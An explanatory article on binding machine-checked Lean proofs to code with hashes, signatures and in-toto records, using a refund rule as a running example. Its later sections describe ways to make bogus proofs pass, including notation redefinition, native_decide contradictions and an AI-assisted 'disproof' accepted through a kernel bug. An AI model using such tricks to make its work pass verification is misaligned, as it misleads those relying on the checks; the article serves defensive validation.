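# Hash-bound attestation of machine-checked proofs and what it guarantees about deployed systems

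## What does it mean to bind a proof to code or rules?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a circuit or a set of rules has a stated property. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language and checked by a computer. Engineers have produced such proofs for compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries.

A machine-checked proof concerns one particular text. The software people use is a file that someone else has compiled and configured, perhaps from a later version of that text. Binding a proof to code means recording exactly which bytes the proof concerns, in a form that outsiders can check. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. A hash-bound attestation is a statement, with evidence of its origin, that the file with a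 given digest passed a given check. The same method works for a list of business rules or access policies, since that is also a string of bytes.

### A refund rule and its theorem

Suppose that a company lets software pay refunds under one rule: a refund may go out only if the amount is at most 500 or a manager has approved it. Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking formal proofs. In a notation close to Lean's, the rule is a short function:

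```
def allowed (amount : Nat) (approved : Bool) : Bool :=
  amount ≤ 500 || approved
```

The function takes a whole number and a yes-or-no value and returns yes or no; the two bars mean "or". The company wants to be sure that no unapproved refund above 500 ever gets through, and that is a theorem about the function:

```
theorem no_large_unapproved_refund
    (amount : Nat) (h : amount > 500) :
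    allowed amount false = false := by
  simp [allowed]
  omega
```

This means that if a whole-number amount exceeds 500 (the hypothesis `h`), the function's answer for that amount without approval is no. The last two lines are the proof. The command `simp` unfolds the definition of `allowed` and reduces the claim to 500 < amount, which `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, derives from `h`.

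The theorem covers every whole number above 500, whereas a test suite would try only 501, 600 and perhaps 10,000. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, used the phrase "For every possible input" to describe what a proof about a data-compression library covers. Real access rules have similar theorems. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, prove that a function that reads a list of "allow" and "deny" decisions always refuses if the list contains a single "deny" anywhere.

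### Model, specification, proof, checker

A machine-checked result has four parts. The first is the model, the formal description of the program and its surroundings that the proof is about. Here the model is the function `allowed`, which treats an amount as a whole number and a manager's approval as a yes-or-no value. Both choices are easy to overlook. The model leaves out currencies, the payment system and how the approval gets set. In Lean, one function can be both the model and the program that runs, but in larger systems the two often differ. By Freer and Subramanian's count, Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has a 1,700-line Lean model and a 15,700-line production implementation in Rust.

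The specification is the formal statement that the proof establishes, together with the definitions it uses. The one above is weaker than it looks. A function that refused every refund would satisfy it, since the theorem forbids certain payments but requires none. It also doesn't limit totals, so it allows ten unapproved refunds of 499 to the same customer. Freer and Subramanian use the term "specification risk" for the danger that the formal statement differs from what its author meant, and they say no checker can rule it out. In one of their examples, Lean's mathematics library defines the derivative of a function as 0 at points where no derivative exists. A theorem about derivatives can then appear to hold without conditions because the definition hides those points.

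The third part is the proof itself, which can come from any source, including a mathematician, an automated search or a language model. Nobody has to trust the source, because the fourth part, the proof checker or kernel, accepts or rejects the complete formal proof. The kernel is a small program; Lean's is about 8,000 lines of C++. Commands such as `simp` and `omega` run outside the kernel and pass it the complete proofs they build, so a bug in one of them does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, according to the Lean reference manual.

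"The checker accepted" therefore means only that the kernel found that the proof establishes this statement from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that a proof uses without proving it, and a theorem that depends on a bad one can't be trusted. If a colleague had added the axiom that every whole number is at most 500, the refund theorem could be proved for any function, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader who checks will find this one. The manual's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first.

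Relying on the kernel's acceptance of a proof also assumes that the kernel works. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a discussion forum post by skybrian, quotes the Lean project's own account of a kernel failure in July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because it exploited an error in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows, and the project had a fix one hour after his report. The episode is a reason to treat "accepted" as the output of a particular version of a particular program.

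### One changed character

Now someone edits the refund function and turns a 5 into a 9:

```
def allowed (amount : Nat) (approved : Bool) : Bool :=
  amount ≤ 900 || approved
```

After the edit, the software will pay a refund of 600 without approval. The checker would reject the old proof if anyone ran it on the new file, because the proof now needs 900 < amount and assumes only 500 < amount. But the edit does not make anyone run the checker. The old proof remains valid for the old text, and the phrase "formally verified" stays on the product page because it doesn't identify which text was verified.

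Later edits have broken trusted software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites a change that the Linux distribution Debian made to its own copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL. The change made secret keys guessable. Nobody had claimed a proof in that case, but a proof about the original OpenSSL would not have protected Debian's users, because their machines ran the modified version.

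The phrase can also be too broad on the day of release. The same paper reports new machine-checked proofs for production cryptographic code and states that, for one package, they cover the portable version but not the SIMD versions, which use a processor's instructions for handling several values at once. A user whose computer picks a SIMD version runs code that the proofs don't cover. Likewise, on kirancodes.me, a programmer's blog, the answer to what "verified as correct" means for the compression library that de Moura had praised begins with a particular theorem about decompressing compressed data. A reader can assess that theorem much more easily than the phrase.

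### What a digest fixes

A digest can supply the missing reference because of two properties that NIST, the US standards agency, defines on its *Hash Functions* page. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest as a given input. For SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests, finding a collision should take about 2^128 computations and finding a second preimage about 2^256.

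Finding a collision takes far less work than finding a second preimage because any two inputs may form the match. A collection of 2^128 digests contains about 2^255 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of agreeing, so a match becomes likely. An attacker seeking a second preimage must match one fixed digest, so the other pairs don't help. Even 2^128 digests are far out of reach, since a machine computing 10^18 per second would need around ten trillion years. For long files, NIST slightly lowers the second-preimage exponent, subtracting the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks. A one-gigabyte file has 2^24 blocks, which leaves 2^232.

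Small edits do not produce similar digests. Adding a full stop to a well-known English sentence changes its SHA-256 digest, in the usual hexadecimal notation, from the first value below to the second:

```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592

The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.
ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c
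```

Changing 500 to 900 in the refund file also changes its digest, from d to d′. Some files must share a digest, since there are more files than digests, but the chance that these two do is about 1 in 2^256. Anyone who holds the verdict "accepted, for the file with digest d" can hash the version with 900, get d′, and see that the verdict is for a different file.

Which of the two work factors matters depends on who is cheating. An outsider who wants to replace the company's published function with a harmful one needs a second preimage. The company needs only a collision, because it wrote the file and could prepare harmless and harmful versions with the same hash, submit the first for checking and ship the second. This was the worry over SHA-1, an older hash function. After researchers estimated that finding a collision would take about 2^63 operations, NIST warned chiefly about cases in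 which one party prepares a message and another signs it, and it disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

A record about the refund rule has to fix the theorem as well as the function, or someone could later substitute a weaker theorem. One way is to hash the two files separately and then hash the two digests together. *MathLedger* (2026), a design for a ledger of attested results, combines a pair of digests this way behind a fixed label and gives a short argument that the combination is binding. Each digest is 32 bytes long, so the joined string splits in only one way, and different pairs always give different strings. Anyone who claimed another pair under the same combined digest would have to produce a collision, meaning two different strings with the same digest.

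### Who vouches for the verdict

Anybody can compute d and write "accepted" next to it, so the maker of such a statement adds a digital signature to show where it comes from. The signer generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. A signing algorithm takes the secret key and a message and returns a signature. A verifying algorithm takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns true or false. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. Signers normally sign the digest of a message instead of the message itself. Collisions are therefore dangerous, because a signature on one of two colliding files is equally valid for the other.

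For the refund rule, the message might read "file d, theorem `no_large_unapproved_refund`, accepted". A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact message, but not whether they ever ran the checker. The signer can also be a machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer, computes digests of the code loaded into it and signs a report of them with a key bound to the hardware (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). *Kettle* (2026), a system for building software in a TEE, puts the SHA-256 digest of a document about the build in the signed report, so any later change to the document causes a mismatch.

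### What a digest leaves out

From the digest alone, without the theorem and the verdict, a stranger learns that a machine is running the file with digest d, but learns nothing about refunds. Sadeghi and Stüble made this point in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) about remote attestation, the procedure by which a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the software on it. The hardware they examined reported a chain of hashes, which they called the platform's configuration. They argued that, for nearly all practical purposes, the party requesting the report wants to know whether the platform has certain properties, such as strict separation between processes, and has no interest in the configuration itself. Imamura, crediting them, states the point for compiled programs: a binary's digest is "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee". Haldar, Chandra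 and Franz reached the same conclusion in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). They wrote that an attested program can have bugs or behave maliciously, and that any assurance about its behaviour rests on trust in the vendor.

Conversely, programs with the same behaviour can have different digests. Adding a comment to the refund function changes d but leaves every refund decision the same. Haldar and colleagues observed that users may apply any subset of a program's patches in any order, so the number of possible binaries grows exponentially and a list of approved digests soon goes out of date. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that content providers unable to examine every configuration would approve a few mainstream ones and shut out the rest, including Linux.

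Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a trusted third party certify that a given configuration provides a given property. A hash-bound proof record also links a digest to a property, but a proof checker does work that the third party would otherwise do by judgement. Sadeghi and Stüble saw something like this as a long-term possibility in proof-carrying code, programs that arrive with a proof the recipient can check. They doubted that it would work at the time, because even the providers who demanded certain properties could not specify them formally. That objection still applies to a property such as "complies with privacy law", but much less to "no unapproved refund above 500", which can be specified in one line.

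### From the statement to the refund

Even a perfect record for the file with digest d is some way from a customer's bank account. The whole distance is a chain:

statement → proof → source → binary → running process → effect in the world

The proof of the refund theorem is about the function in the source file. A compiler turns the source into a binary, a different file with its own digest. An operating system loads the binary into memory and starts a process, and eventually money leaves an account. Digests can connect the source, binary and loaded code, because all three consist of bytes that a machine can hash. They cannot show whether the theorem states what the company needed, and the payment has no digest. Each step can also fail even if every earlier step is correct. For example, a compiler can mistranslate the comparison with 500, an operator can start last month's binary, or a support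 clerk can pay a refund through a separate tool that never calls `allowed`.

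## What does an attestation record have to contain?

An attestation record can cover only the parts of this chain that consist of bytes and settings. It should identify every such part that the verdict depended on, because anyone can change an omitted part and still present a valid record.

Suppose that the company now keeps the refund rule in three files. `Refund.lean` holds the function `allowed`, `RefundSpec.lean` states the theorem, and `RefundProof.lean` proves it under the old name, `no_large_unapproved_refund`. The statement has become a definition of its own, in which `∀` means "for every" and the arrow means "implies":

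```
def RefundSafe : Prop :=
  ∀ amount : Nat, amount > 500 → allowed amount false = false
```

### The fields and the substitutions they prevent

The digest of the source or rule file prevents someone from presenting an old proof with new code, but it does not keep a rule secret. If outsiders can guess everything in a confidential refund rule except the limit, they can hash the file with every limit from 1 to 10,000 and see which digest matches. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard for decisions under secret policies, therefore requires random padding for any rule set that is easy to guess.

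If the record omits the specification's digest, someone can weaken what the theorem states while keeping its name. Suppose they change 500 to 5000 in `RefundSpec.lean` and 500 to 900 in `Refund.lean`. `RefundSafe` is then true again, and the proof file can stay as it was, because the claim now reduces to 900 < amount, which follows from 5000 < amount. The checker accepts `no_large_unapproved_refund`, and the software pays a refund of 600 without approval.

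The proof's own digest matters less, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough. But it lets other people repeat the same check, and it becomes important when someone finds an error in the checker. After the Lean kernel failure of July 2026, an auditor without the proof's digest could not tell whether the kernel had accepted a valid proof or one that exploited the error.

Dependencies are the files that these three import, directly or through other files. Suppose the company moves the figure 500 into a shared file, `Limits.lean`, as `limit`, and the function and the theorem both refer to it. Someone then sets `limit` to 900. The digests of the three refund files stay the same, and even a fresh run of the checker accepts the proof, because it is still true that no unapproved refund above `limit` gets through. A different library version can cause the same problem by changing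 a definition without changing its name.

The build configuration consists of the options and commands for the run. Lean's debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` makes it add theorems without sending them to the kernel. A configuration file can also leave `RefundProof.lean` off the list of files to compile, so nothing checks the proof and the run ends without an error. *Lifecycle Attestation for a High Assurance, Model-Based Developer Workflow* covers more, measuring system models, requirements, build tools, the tools' outputs and the finished executables together.

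The record should name the checker and its version. Otherwise, a verdict from a kernel with a known error looks the same as one from the repaired kernel. The record should also include the digest of the checker's binary, because anyone can put the same version number on a modified program.

The list of permitted axioms guards against unfinished proofs. In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning, because Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`. A sensible list for Lean contains only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the standard axioms on which most Lean mathematics rests. The verifier confirms that the theorem uses no others.

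A record also needs an explicit verdict so that a failed run cannot be mistaken for a successful one. Fatonie and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for a policy decision: the policy allowed the action, a rule denied it, no rule authorised it, or the software could not evaluate the policy. A proof record needs to distinguish at least "accepted", "rejected" and "not completed", since a checker running out of memory does not show that the proof is invalid.

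The time of the check matters when rules change. If the company lowers its limit to 200 next month, the old function, theorem and proof will still be consistent with each other and with their record, so someone who reinstalls the old files can show a perfect match. A date helps only readers who know when the rule changed, so some formats add an expiry date. Fatonie and colleagues put one on each decision. They also accept a superseded rule set for a limited period, but warn that a long period lets a withdrawn rule continue to authorise actions.

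Finally, a record must identify its issuer, because otherwise it could come from anyone. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for build records, also requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and build platform. For example, GitHub may sign for its own build service, GitHub Actions, but not for Google Cloud Build.

The name of a field in an attestation record doesn't guarantee what the field contains. The verification package of RuVector, a software library for vector operations, defines an 82-byte proof record with a "proof term hash" and an "environment hash". In version 0.1.1, the function that creates the record computes neither with a hash function. It fills the proof term hash with an identification number and a count of terms, and the environment hash with a count of symbols, then pads both with zeros. Two environments with the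 same number of symbols therefore get the same "hash", whatever axioms they contain. The record also has no field for the subject, the specification, the permitted axioms, the verdict or the issuer.

### The in-toto Statement and the DSSE envelope

The open-source project in-toto publishes a common format for claims about how people produce software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a Statement is an object in JSON, a text format for named values, with four fields:

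- `_type` identifies the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the artefacts, each with a digest and, optionally, a name.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim.
- `predicate` holds the details of the claim.

For the refund rule, the subject is `Refund.lean` and the predicate holds the remaining fields. Software matches subjects only by digest, so a correct file name doesn't show that the file is the attested one. A general-purpose tool can't be expected to check digests inside the predicate, such as that of `RefundSpec.lean`, so the verifier has to compare those.

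An artefact can have several digests, one for each hash function, and the specification treats two sets of digests as matching if any one digest agrees. Listing more digests can therefore weaken a record. Suppose a record gives both SHA-1 and SHA-256 values for the refund function, and the company has prepared a harmful version with the same SHA-1 digest. The two sets would match even though their SHA-256 values differ. The specification leaves the issuer and verifier to agree on acceptable algorithms. The verifier should insist on SHA-256, since in-toto's Go library, as documented on pkg.go.dev, also defines names for SHA-1 and the even older MD5.

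The Statement travels inside a signing envelope, DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* documentation shows its layout: the payload in Base64, an encoding of bytes as plain text, then the payload's type and a list of signatures with key identifiers. The signature covers a string whose formula appears in Sigstore's *package dsse*. For a Statement of 1,412 bytes, the string begins like this:

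```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1412 {"_type": ...
```

The numbers are the lengths of the type and of the payload. They fix where each part ends, so nobody can move characters from one to the other and keep the signature valid. The signature also covers the type, so an attacker cannot present a signed Statement as another kind of document. The key identifier is outside the signed string, so a verifier can use it only as a hint about which key to try.

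Editing the payload invalidates the signature. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal for records of what AI coding agents did, points out that the envelope does not prevent deletion. A company could delete a record marked "rejected", change the theorem and try again, unless a public log preserves the first attempt.

### SLSA provenance and the missing type for proofs

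SLSA provenance is an in-toto predicate type for recording that a particular platform built an artefact in a particular way. It gives the type of build, the parameters that the user set, the files that the build fetched, the platform's identity and, optionally, the start and finish times. In SLSA's example, the user's parameter is the branch `main`, and the list of dependencies gives the exact commit to which `main` pointed, because the branch can later point to different files. Verifiers must check the user's parameters and should reject any that they do not recognise. SLSA also advises developers to keep compiler flags in a file beside the source code, so that checking the source also checks the flags.

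A provenance record for the refund program would have the binary as its subject and `Refund.lean` among its dependencies, while the proof record has `Refund.lean` as its subject. The digest of `Refund.lean` appears in both records and links them. Neither record replaces the other, since provenance contains nothing about theorems.

There appears to be no standard predicate type for formal proofs. The maintainers of in-toto vet predicate types for common uses and take proposals for new ones. The June 2026 list in Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates*, a guide to release checks, covers provenance, lists of components, test results, vulnerability scans, releases and a few others, but not proofs. SLSA designed the type for verification summaries to report the SLSA level that an artefact reached, rather than proof results. The closest match may be *Software Supply Chain Attribute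 Integrity (SCAI)* (2022), a format for claims about an artefact's security behaviour with supporting evidence. An issuer could claim "No unapproved refund above 500" and attach the proof as evidence, but would still have to decide how to record the axioms and the kernel.

A company can define its own predicate type. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* page shows how to sign any file as a predicate with the command-line tool cosign. Other people's software can check the signature and the subject, but it has no definition of "accepted".

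### Fixing the bytes before hashing

The JSON texts `{"limit":500,"currency":"EUR"}` and `{"currency":"EUR", "limit":5e2}` carry the same information, but their digests differ because their bytes differ. DSSE avoids this problem for signatures by keeping the signed bytes unchanged. The problem remains when two parties build the same record separately, or when a program rewrites a JSON rule file. They then need a canonical form, a single agreed way to write each value. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme sorts the property names, removes optional spaces and standardizes how numbers are written, which turns both texts into `{"currency":"EUR","limit":500}`.

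*Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), applies this scheme and then SHA-256. It requires verifiers to recompute every digest and to compare only digests made with the same fields left out and the same encoding. An earlier version of the method also deleted empty lists, empty objects and null values before hashing. Mih and Sokolov withdrew that step in August 2026, after auditing 203 records and finding that it had changed the bytes of 12. In a proof record the step would be dangerous, because a record with an empty list of permitted axioms would have the same digest as a record with no axiom field. Under SLSA's rules, readers likewise treat empty and missing fields alike, so an issuer who permits no axioms should write the word "none" instead of an empty list.

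Canonicalisation can also merge values that differ. The scheme reads numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every whole number above 2^53. The account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become identical, so a rule that blocks one would have the same digest as a rule that blocks the other. Mih and Sokolov leave it to each record format to require exact strings where this matters.

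The same source text can also be stored as different bytes. The symbol `≤` in the refund function takes three bytes in UTF-8 and two in UTF-16, and Windows editors often end each line with two characters where Linux editors use one. The resulting digest mismatches are false alarms. Ignoring spacing before hashing would prevent some of them, but in Python, where indentation decides which statements belong to an `if`, two programs with different behaviour could then have the same digest. It is safer to hash the raw bytes and use one encoding throughout the project.

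A file's meaning can depend partly on other files. A regional office's refund file might contain only the line "as head office, but in euros", so its digest would fix almost nothing. SLSA's example is a build script that fetches `foo.sh`, which in turn fetches `bar.tar.gz`. Both belong in the list of dependencies, but SLSA requires only a best effort to make that list complete, even at Build Level 3. That is too lenient for a proof record, as `Limits.lean` showed. The issuer should list every file that the checker loads or, for inherited rules, expand the whole set into one text and hash that. The program that does the expansion could make a mistake, so the record then has to identify that program too.

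To hash many files as one, a program lists each path with the file's digest, sorts the list by path and hashes the list. The list must include the paths, because if it held only sorted digests, someone could swap the contents of `allow.txt` and `deny.txt` without changing the final hash.

### Git commits as digests

Git already works this way. A tree object lists file names with the digests of their contents, and a commit identifier is the digest of a short text that contains the tree's digest, the preceding commits, the author, the date and the message. Changing any file therefore changes the commit identifier. Changing only the message does too, so commits with different identifiers can hold identical files. in-toto accepts both `gitCommit` and `gitTree` as digest types.

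Git's original hash function is SHA-1. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. A dishonest author would need a collision of this kind to replace a checked file without changing its digest. Git 2.13, released the same year, switched to a SHA-1 implementation that detects and rejects files with traces of known collision attacks. Git 2.29, released in 2020, added support for repositories that use SHA-256 for every identifier, but it does not convert older repositories automatically.

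Lean's build tool pins libraries by Git commit, so a record that copies those pins inherits the weakness of SHA-1 if the library's repository still uses it. Adding a SHA-256 digest of the library's files to the record removes this problem, and the commit identifier can stay to show where to find the files.

### How the verdict was reached

"Accepted" can mean several things. The company may have run the checker itself, or an outside laboratory may have run it. The issuer may have supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. Or the files may be public, so anyone can repeat the check.

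In *ERC-8354*, a `mechanism` tag labels these cases as self-attested, independently mediated, zero-knowledge against a secret policy, or publicly recomputable. The idea came from a commenter on Fatonie and colleagues' discussion thread for the draft, who warned from experience with published verdicts that, without a tag, different guarantees get "silently conflated into one green checkmark". The tag is part of the payload that the draft recommends writing to a shared registry, not part of its mandatory core. The IETF draft *External Verifier Contract* (2026) uses the same envelope for signature-based, zero-knowledge and third-party verdicts, so readers can tell them apart only if the issuer fills in an optional field.

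A single tag may be too coarse. The same commenter treated confidentiality and public recomputation as separate properties, and an outside laboratory can check files that anyone else can also check. The tag is also the issuer's own claim. Readers can test "publicly recomputable" by rerunning the check, but to test "independently mediated" they have to find out who the mediator is.

Even the strongest tag describes only how the verdict was produced. Fatonie and colleagues note that a policy of "always allow" produces valid zero-knowledge proofs. Their design was still a draft in August 2026, and its reference implementation was unaudited and handled only a simple list of permitted actions.

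### The refund record, written out and checked

Suppose an outside laboratory checks the refund rule and issues this Statement. The digests are invented, the type addresses are shortened, and N stands for a Lean release that contains the July 2026 fix.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "Refund.lean", "digest": { "sha256": "9f41c07a..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:lean-proof:v1",
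  "predicate": {
    "specification": { "name": "RefundSafe",
                       "file": "RefundSpec.lean", "sha256": "27be90d3..." },
    "proof": { "theorem": "no_large_unapproved_refund",
               "file": "RefundProof.lean", "sha256": "c5180e6f..." },
    "dependencies": [
      { "name": "Lean core library", "sha256": "e06d7b21..." }
    ],
    "configuration": { "file": "lakefile.toml", "sha256": "70af35b8..." },
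    "checker": { "name": "Lean", "version": "4.N.0", "sha256": "b8932e4c..." },
    "permittedAxioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"],
    "verdict": "accepted",
    "mechanism": "public-recomputable",
    "checkedOn": "2026-10-05T09:30:00Z",
    "issuer": "Example Proof Laboratory"
  }
}
```

A real record has to contain all 64 characters of each digest. Eight characters encode 32 bits, so an attacker could find another file that matches them in about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make within an hour.

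The company's bank now wants to check the record before it lets the software move money. The table shows the bank's check in two cases. In the first, the company sends the record with the genuine files. In the second, it sends the same record with the doctored pair from earlier, a function with a limit of 900 and a statement about refunds above 5000.

| Field | What the bank does | Genuine files | Doctored files |
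|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Verifies the signature with the laboratory's public key | Valid | Valid |
| Predicate type | Looks up the definition of the type | Known | Known |
| Subject | Hashes `Refund.lean` | Match | **Mismatch** |
| Specification | Hashes `RefundSpec.lean` and reads it | Match | **Mismatch** |
| Proof | Hashes `RefundProof.lean` | Match | Match |
| Dependencies | Hashes Lean's core library | Match | Match |
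| Configuration | Hashes `lakefile.toml` and looks for options that skip the kernel | Match, none found | Match, none found |
| Checker | Compares the digest with the one for the official release | Match | Match |
| Axioms | Lists the theorem's axioms with Lean | All permitted | All permitted |
| Verdict | Reads the field | Accepted | Accepted |
| Mechanism | Runs the checker again | Accepted | Accepted |
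| Time | Asks whether the rule has changed since 5 October | No change | No change |

The doctored files pass ten of the twelve checks, including a fresh run of the checker. They fail only the checks on the digests of the function and the statement. The bank must also get the laboratory's public key from a source other than the company. Otherwise, the company could sign its own record under the laboratory's name.

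The hash of `RefundSpec.lean` lets the bank confirm that it has the statement the laboratory checked. Somebody at the bank still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the promise the bank wants. If the company kept its files confidential, the bank could neither read the statement nor rerun the checker, and its only evidence for "accepted" would be the laboratory's signature.

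## How is the proof checked before a record is issued?

In the refund example, the laboratory ran Lean before it wrote "accepted", and the bank ran Lean again. Running Lean can mean building the project and seeing no errors, or it can mean comparing the theorem's statement with a trusted copy and replaying the proof through two separate kernels. A clean build is good evidence when the author wants a correct proof and may have made a mistake, but weak evidence when the author only wants the proof accepted.

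### Elaboration and the kernel's check

Lean processes a proof file in two stages. The first, elaboration, turns the author's text into terms, which are explicit expressions with no shorthand. In this stage, Lean looks up the meaning of each symbol, fills in what the author omitted and runs commands such as `simp` and `omega`, which write out the proof as a term. In the second stage, the kernel checks that the finished term proves the finished statement.

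The terms that the kernel checks can be far longer than the source text they come from. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion thread that Breitner (2026) started, James Hanson mentioned a one-line theorem about adding whole numbers. The theorem and the definitions it relies on fill 572 lines in Lean's export format. People therefore judge a proof by its source text, which the kernel does not process.

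Elaboration also runs the author's code. Authors can define their own notation, commands and tactics (proof-writing programs) in Lean itself, and this code can do anything other programs can, such as change files. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, warns that just building a malicious library can compromise the computer and make any later check on it meaningless. In an ordinary build, the author's code runs in the same process as the kernel and determines which terms the kernel receives.

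### What a successful build can hide

Lean warns about a `sorry` only in the theorem that contains it. If `RefundProof.lean` uses an imported lemma whose proof is `sorry`, the editor still displays the double blue check mark of a proved theorem beside the refund theorem. An added axiom, such as the earlier one that every whole number is at most 500, causes no warning. The command `#print axioms` reveals both, because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through the results it uses.

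The ordinary tactic `decide` proves a statement by calculation and has the kernel confirm the calculation from the definitions, which can be slow. With `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the definitions to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. If the machine code and the definitions ever disagree, an author can prove a contradiction.

Geoffrey Irving found such a disagreement in October 2025 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). He set a 64-bit integer to 2^64, which wraps around to 0, and subtracted 1. The kernel calculated the correct result, 2^64 − 1, but the compiled code gave 1. Irving proved one equation with each method and combined them into a proof of False.

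Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used the same approach with text. By definition, a one-byte slice of a string at an extremely high position is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The paper used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue check marks, in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

For this proof, `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and one called `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The Lean manual calls the axiom that marks native evaluation `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a verifier who searched only for that name would miss the fake proof. A verifier who accepts only the three standard axioms would reject it, but would also reject legitimate proofs that use tactics such as `bv_decide`, which rely on native evaluation too. The manual describes those uses as generally trustworthy, but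 outside checkers cannot repeat them because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

An author can also leave the axioms alone and change what the words mean. This version of `RefundProof.lean` compiles:

```
import RefundSpec

local notation "RefundSafe" => True

theorem no_large_unapproved_refund : RefundSafe := trivial
```

The third line makes Lean read `RefundSafe` as `True`, which has a one-word proof, so the theorem is no longer about refunds. The kernel accepts it, and `#print axioms` lists no axioms. `Refund.lean` and `RefundSpec.lean` are unchanged, so their digests match. If the laboratory had only built the project and listed the axioms, its record would pass all twelve of the bank's checks, because none of them compares the theorem with the definition in `RefundSpec.lean`.

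*FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) lists further tricks known by October 2025. An author's code could insert fake theorems, redefine Lean's keywords, or crash Lean so that it never recorded the theorem and had nothing to reject. Another trick used a bug that made `#print axioms` report no axioms for a theorem that used some.

### The Lean manual's levels of validation

The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. It then describes four checks, each stronger than the one before:

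| Check | What it involves | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double blue check mark, or a build without errors or warnings | Lean elaborates the file and the kernel checks the proofs | Catches gaps in the theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics | Imported files contain `sorry` or bad axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Lean lists the axioms behind the theorem | Catches `sorry` anywhere, custom axioms and native evaluation | The author's code adds a theorem without a kernel check |
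| `lean4checker --fresh` | A separate program replays the compiled proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | The author changes what the statement means or corrupts the compiled files |
| Comparator | A tool builds the submission in a sandbox and compares it with a trusted statement | Catches changed statements and contains hostile build code | The trusted statement is wrong, the kernel has a bug or the sandbox leaks |

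The notation trick passes the first three checks because the file contains a valid proof of `True`. The manual recommends `lean4checker` for routine use and reserves Comparator for high-risk cases, such as marketplaces for proofs and competitions with large prizes. An attestation record resembles the high-risk cases if people who don't know the author will rely on it.

### How Comparator checks a submission

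The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built Comparator to support a series of competitions for AI systems in mathematics. The person who wants the proof writes a short challenge file. For the refund rule, the bank would write this one:

```
import RefundSpec

theorem no_large_unapproved_refund : RefundSafe := sorry
```

The bank also writes a configuration file with the name of the theorem and the permitted axioms. The company's submission must contain a theorem with the same name and a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, sets out the procedure:

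1. Comparator builds the challenge inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that a program called landrun provides. The build can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device folder.
2. Another program, lean4export, converts the compiled challenge into a text format. It also runs in a sandbox.
3. Comparator builds and exports the submission in the same way.
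4. It compares the two exports, checking that every definition used in the statement, directly or through other definitions, is the same in both.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the exported submission through the Lean kernel.

The fourth step defeats the notation trick, because the submitted theorem states `True` and the challenge states `RefundSafe`. It also protects the program, because `RefundSafe` refers to `allowed`, and Comparator would reject a submission in which `allowed` paid refunds of up to 900. Comparator compares symbol by symbol, as its developer, Henrik Böving, explained in the thread that Rute started. A submission that writes `500 < amount` where the challenge has `amount > 500` therefore also fails, although the two mean the same thing.

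Exporting protects the checker from compiled Lean files. Lean loads these files directly into memory and follows the pointers in them, so an attacker could use a corrupted file to take control of any program that opens it. In Comparator, only the sandboxed exporter opens them. Böving reasoned that an attacker who took over the exporter could only send false data to the verifier. The statement in that data would still have to match the challenge, and the kernel would still have to accept the proof.

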